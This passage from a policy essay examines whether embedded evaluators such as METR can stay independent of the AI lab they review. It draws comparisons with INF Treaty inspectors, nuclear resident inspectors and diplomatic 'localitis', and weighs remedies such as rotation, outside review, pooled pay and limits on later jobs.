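The review is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it first appears, because METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Agreeing on other grounds was reasonable, but it meant the criticism did Anthropic little harm. In the March review, METR also found several claims weak but the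 conclusion acceptable, and the November review followed the same pattern. METR did not reject Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk in any of the three reviews, though that may be because Anthropic was right each time.

METR was also lenient, or at least patient, on some points. It treated the small sample as a minor issue, and it said it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it had seen only summaries of those conversations. Pell similarly trusted a file that the works had selected for her, but METR told its readers what it had not seen.

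The reviewers also worked from outside Anthropic, reading documents and questioning its staff in a shared Slack channel several months before six of their colleagues got desks at the company. The May review therefore shows that shared training and a working relationship had not silenced METR by then. It also provides a baseline for judging the embedded team's reviews. If those become gentler while the quality of Anthropic's arguments stays about the same, that would be a reason for concern.

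### Six people and a large company

Even a fully independent embedded evaluator may miss a problem because she never gets to it. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic announced the METR arrangement. He argued that a team with an employee's level of access would receive as much material as an employee does, including incident reports, test results and records of training runs. In his view, the team would spend most of its time keeping up with this material and would also have to design its own evaluations.

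Krell used Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners to criticize the company, noting that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. An AI lab may need fewer observers, since these banks are bigger and more varied than Anthropic. Krell's industry sells security testing, but his warning fits what happened at Davis-Besse, where one resident inspector covered the plant for about a year while the leak grew. John Strand, who owns another security firm, told the same magazine that the arrangement was the best news he had seen all week.

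An overloaded evaluator may start to behave like a captured one. If she can't read 3,000 transcripts, she will ask a helpful engineer which 30 matter, and may be grateful for the answer. The engineer might choose honestly and still leave out the most worrying one, because he shares his team's view of what is normal. Reading a random sample of the transcripts would protect her against this. A log of what she asked for, received and had no time to read would help others tell later whether she had been overwhelmed or had chosen to ignore problems.

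Krell wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. Extra people would relieve the overload, but if they all came from the same few organisations, the team would be just as dependent on Anthropic's explanations.

### Inspectors at the missile plants

A government might one day want to station its own observers inside another country's AI labs. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly stationed inspectors at each other's missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty, which came into force in June 1988, banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For 13 years, each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, west of the Ural Mountains, and Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors watched a plant at Magna in Utah.

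Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two looked alike from outside, so the Americans had to make sure that no SS-20 left the factory passed off as an SS-25. Magna had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, which the treaty also banned.

The inspectors watched the gates and the perimeter, and did not enter the production buildings. At Votkinsk they could measure and weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray missiles in their containers, and look inside a container up to eight times a year. These checks left little to an inspector's judgement, so growing fond of the guards would have had little effect on the results. The posts were permanent, but the inspectors rotated, typically staying for weeks or months at a time.

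In the most serious dispute at Votkinsk, in March 1990, the plant sent out missiles without letting the American inspectors X-ray them, while the two governments disagreed about how to use the new X-ray machine. The inspectors objected and reported the matter, which the governments later settled. The episode does not suggest that the inspectors had become too friendly with their hosts. There is also no well-known case of an INF inspector shading a report to please the host, but this is only limited comfort, because the treaty did not require anyone to measure objectivity and a softened report might never have come to light.

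Several features of the arrangement made it hard for inspectors to side with the host. The inspectors' own government employed them and decided how to respond to a violation. They had little prospect of a career at a foreign missile factory, and they could not travel freely around the host country or inside the plant. Each government also knew that if it treated the other's inspectors badly, its own inspectors might be treated the same way.

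A foreign observer in an AI lab would keep the first of these protections, but what she had to judge would be much less clear-cut. An INF inspector had to identify a missile, whereas an AI evaluator may have to judge whether an argument about a new model is convincing. Governments could make the job more like the one at Votkinsk by giving observers narrow questions, such as whether a company had stopped a training run it had promised to stop. Observers would still need trustworthy records of what the company's computers were doing, because they would have no large object like a missile to check at a gate.

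The observer's own government could also weaken her findings. If it valued good relations with the host state, its officials might return her draft and ask for more evidence, as Pell's supervisor did.

### Diplomats and "localitis"

Diplomats live in the host country and depend on its officials for much of what they learn. They call it "localitis" when a colleague begins to argue the host country's case to his own government. American diplomats commonly serve two or three years in one post, partly to prevent this and partly to share out the hard postings.

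Henry Kissinger, who was secretary of state in the mid-1970s, thought that moving diplomats between countries was not enough if they kept returning to the same region. To broaden their outlook, he had the foreign service send more of its regional specialists to other parts of the world, but this also took them away from the languages and politics they knew best. The NRC faces the same trade-off when it decides whether to move an inspector who knows one reactor well. An AI evaluator who moved between labs would at least find similar technology at the next one.

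A suspicion of localitis can also be mistaken. John Service, an American diplomat in China during the Second World War, reported that the Nationalist government was weak and its Communist opponents were gaining support. The Communists won in 1949. The State Department dismissed Service in 1951 after a review board doubted his loyalty, and he returned to his job only after a Supreme Court ruling in 1957. His superiors needed to know whether his reports were accurate, and accusing him of sympathy did not answer that. A government could make the same mistake with a reassuring report from its observer in a foreign AI lab if it asked only whether she sympathized with the lab.

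### Hostility and spying

Foreign observers may well become hostile to their hosts rather than attached to them. The NRC rightly counts antagonism as a failure of objectivity, because a hostile observer can misread an ordinary delay as concealment. The host then tells her less, which makes her more suspicious. This could also happen to a domestic evaluator whose requests a lab keeps refusing.

Hosts have reason to worry that inspectors will spy on them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and after these reports its government could present its obstruction as self-defence. The INF Treaty limited this danger by letting the host examine the inspectors' equipment and by keeping the inspectors out of most of the factory.

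Limits like these are harder to draw in an AI lab. A person quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky a model is. A description of a faster training method might help an observer judge how soon a model will become dangerous, but it would also be valuable to a rival company in her own country. Labs would probably show a foreign state's observers less than Anthropic shows METR, so the observers would depend even more on their hosts' explanations.

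### Which remedies would survive in a small field

Rotating AI evaluators loses less technical knowledge than rotating nuclear inspectors. A pump may stay in the same place for 30 years, but a lab replaces its leading model within months, so an evaluator's technical knowledge goes out of date even if she stays. When she leaves, the team would still lose her knowledge of who keeps which records and what the company promised a year ago. Staggered tours would preserve some of it, because some members would always have been there for a while.

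The supply of people is a bigger problem. To protect their secrets, labs may insist on a gap between assignments. Suppose three companies each have six evaluators, and each evaluator must spend a year on other work after a tour of *T* years. She is then available for only *T* years out of every *T* + 1, so filling the 18 posts takes 18(*T* + 1)/*T* people:

| Length of tour | People needed to fill 18 posts |
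|---|---|
| 6 months | 54 |
| 1 year | 36 |
| 2 years | 27 |
| 3 years | 24 |

METR's website lists at least 25 technical staff, who also have other work. Six-month tours would probably exhaust the supply of experienced evaluators, but tours of two or three years look feasible if several organisations take part. An evaluator who served two years at each of the three companies in turn would be away from the first for seven years before returning.

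Rotation can't correct for beliefs that evaluators share, but pairing evaluators from different backgrounds can help. A METR researcher and a former bank examiner would be less likely to reassure each other than two METR researchers with the same friends at Anthropic. The examiner could be useful without being an expert in machine learning. Anyone who could compare 16 survey answers with a summary could have found the mistake in Anthropic's February report. Much of an evaluator's work is checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and who approved an exception, so labs and evaluators could recruit for it from auditing, accident investigation and other kinds of inspection, which would also ease the shortage.

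Outside review is probably the most valuable remedy, because it can work even when the embedded team does not realise it has become lenient. A second group, with no daily contact with the lab, would receive the same evidence for a sample of cases and reach its own verdict before seeing the embedded team's. This requires only a few experts for a few weeks, but the lab has to let them see the confidential evidence. If the lab redacts the material that matters most, the second group can check little more than the wording of the report.

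Pay from a common pool would matter most for evaluators such as Faculty, which Anthropic pays directly. It would change less for METR, which already manages without the labs' money, though the pool could pay for computing power that METR now gets free. It could also support newcomers who would otherwise need a lab as a customer. The experiment in Gujarat also used random assignment, but there are so few qualified organisations that random assignment would sometimes send a team to a lab that knew it well. An independent body could still choose among the available teams and prevent a lab from avoiding its harshest critic.

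Paying evaluators more might also make a job at the host less attractive. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". But employees of AI companies often also receive shares, which can be worth more than their salaries. An evaluator who received shares in her host would have a stake in its success.

Limits on later jobs are difficult to design because the labs employ so many of the people who understand advanced AI. A lifelong ban on working for any lab would discourage good candidates from becoming evaluators. Evaluators would more easily accept a ban of perhaps a year on joining a company they had assessed. A year is a long time in this field, but the labs also want evaluators to spend a year away from their competitors, and the same year could meet both requirements. During that year, the common pool would pay them to review other teams' work.

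Recusal, or stepping back from decisions about a company one is connected to, is a weaker substitute. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, the chair of a British government-backed agency, took a senior policy post at Anthropic and would recuse himself from matters involving the company. He can do this because the agency deals with many other matters, but an embedded evaluator who hopes to work for her host would have to recuse herself from her entire assignment.
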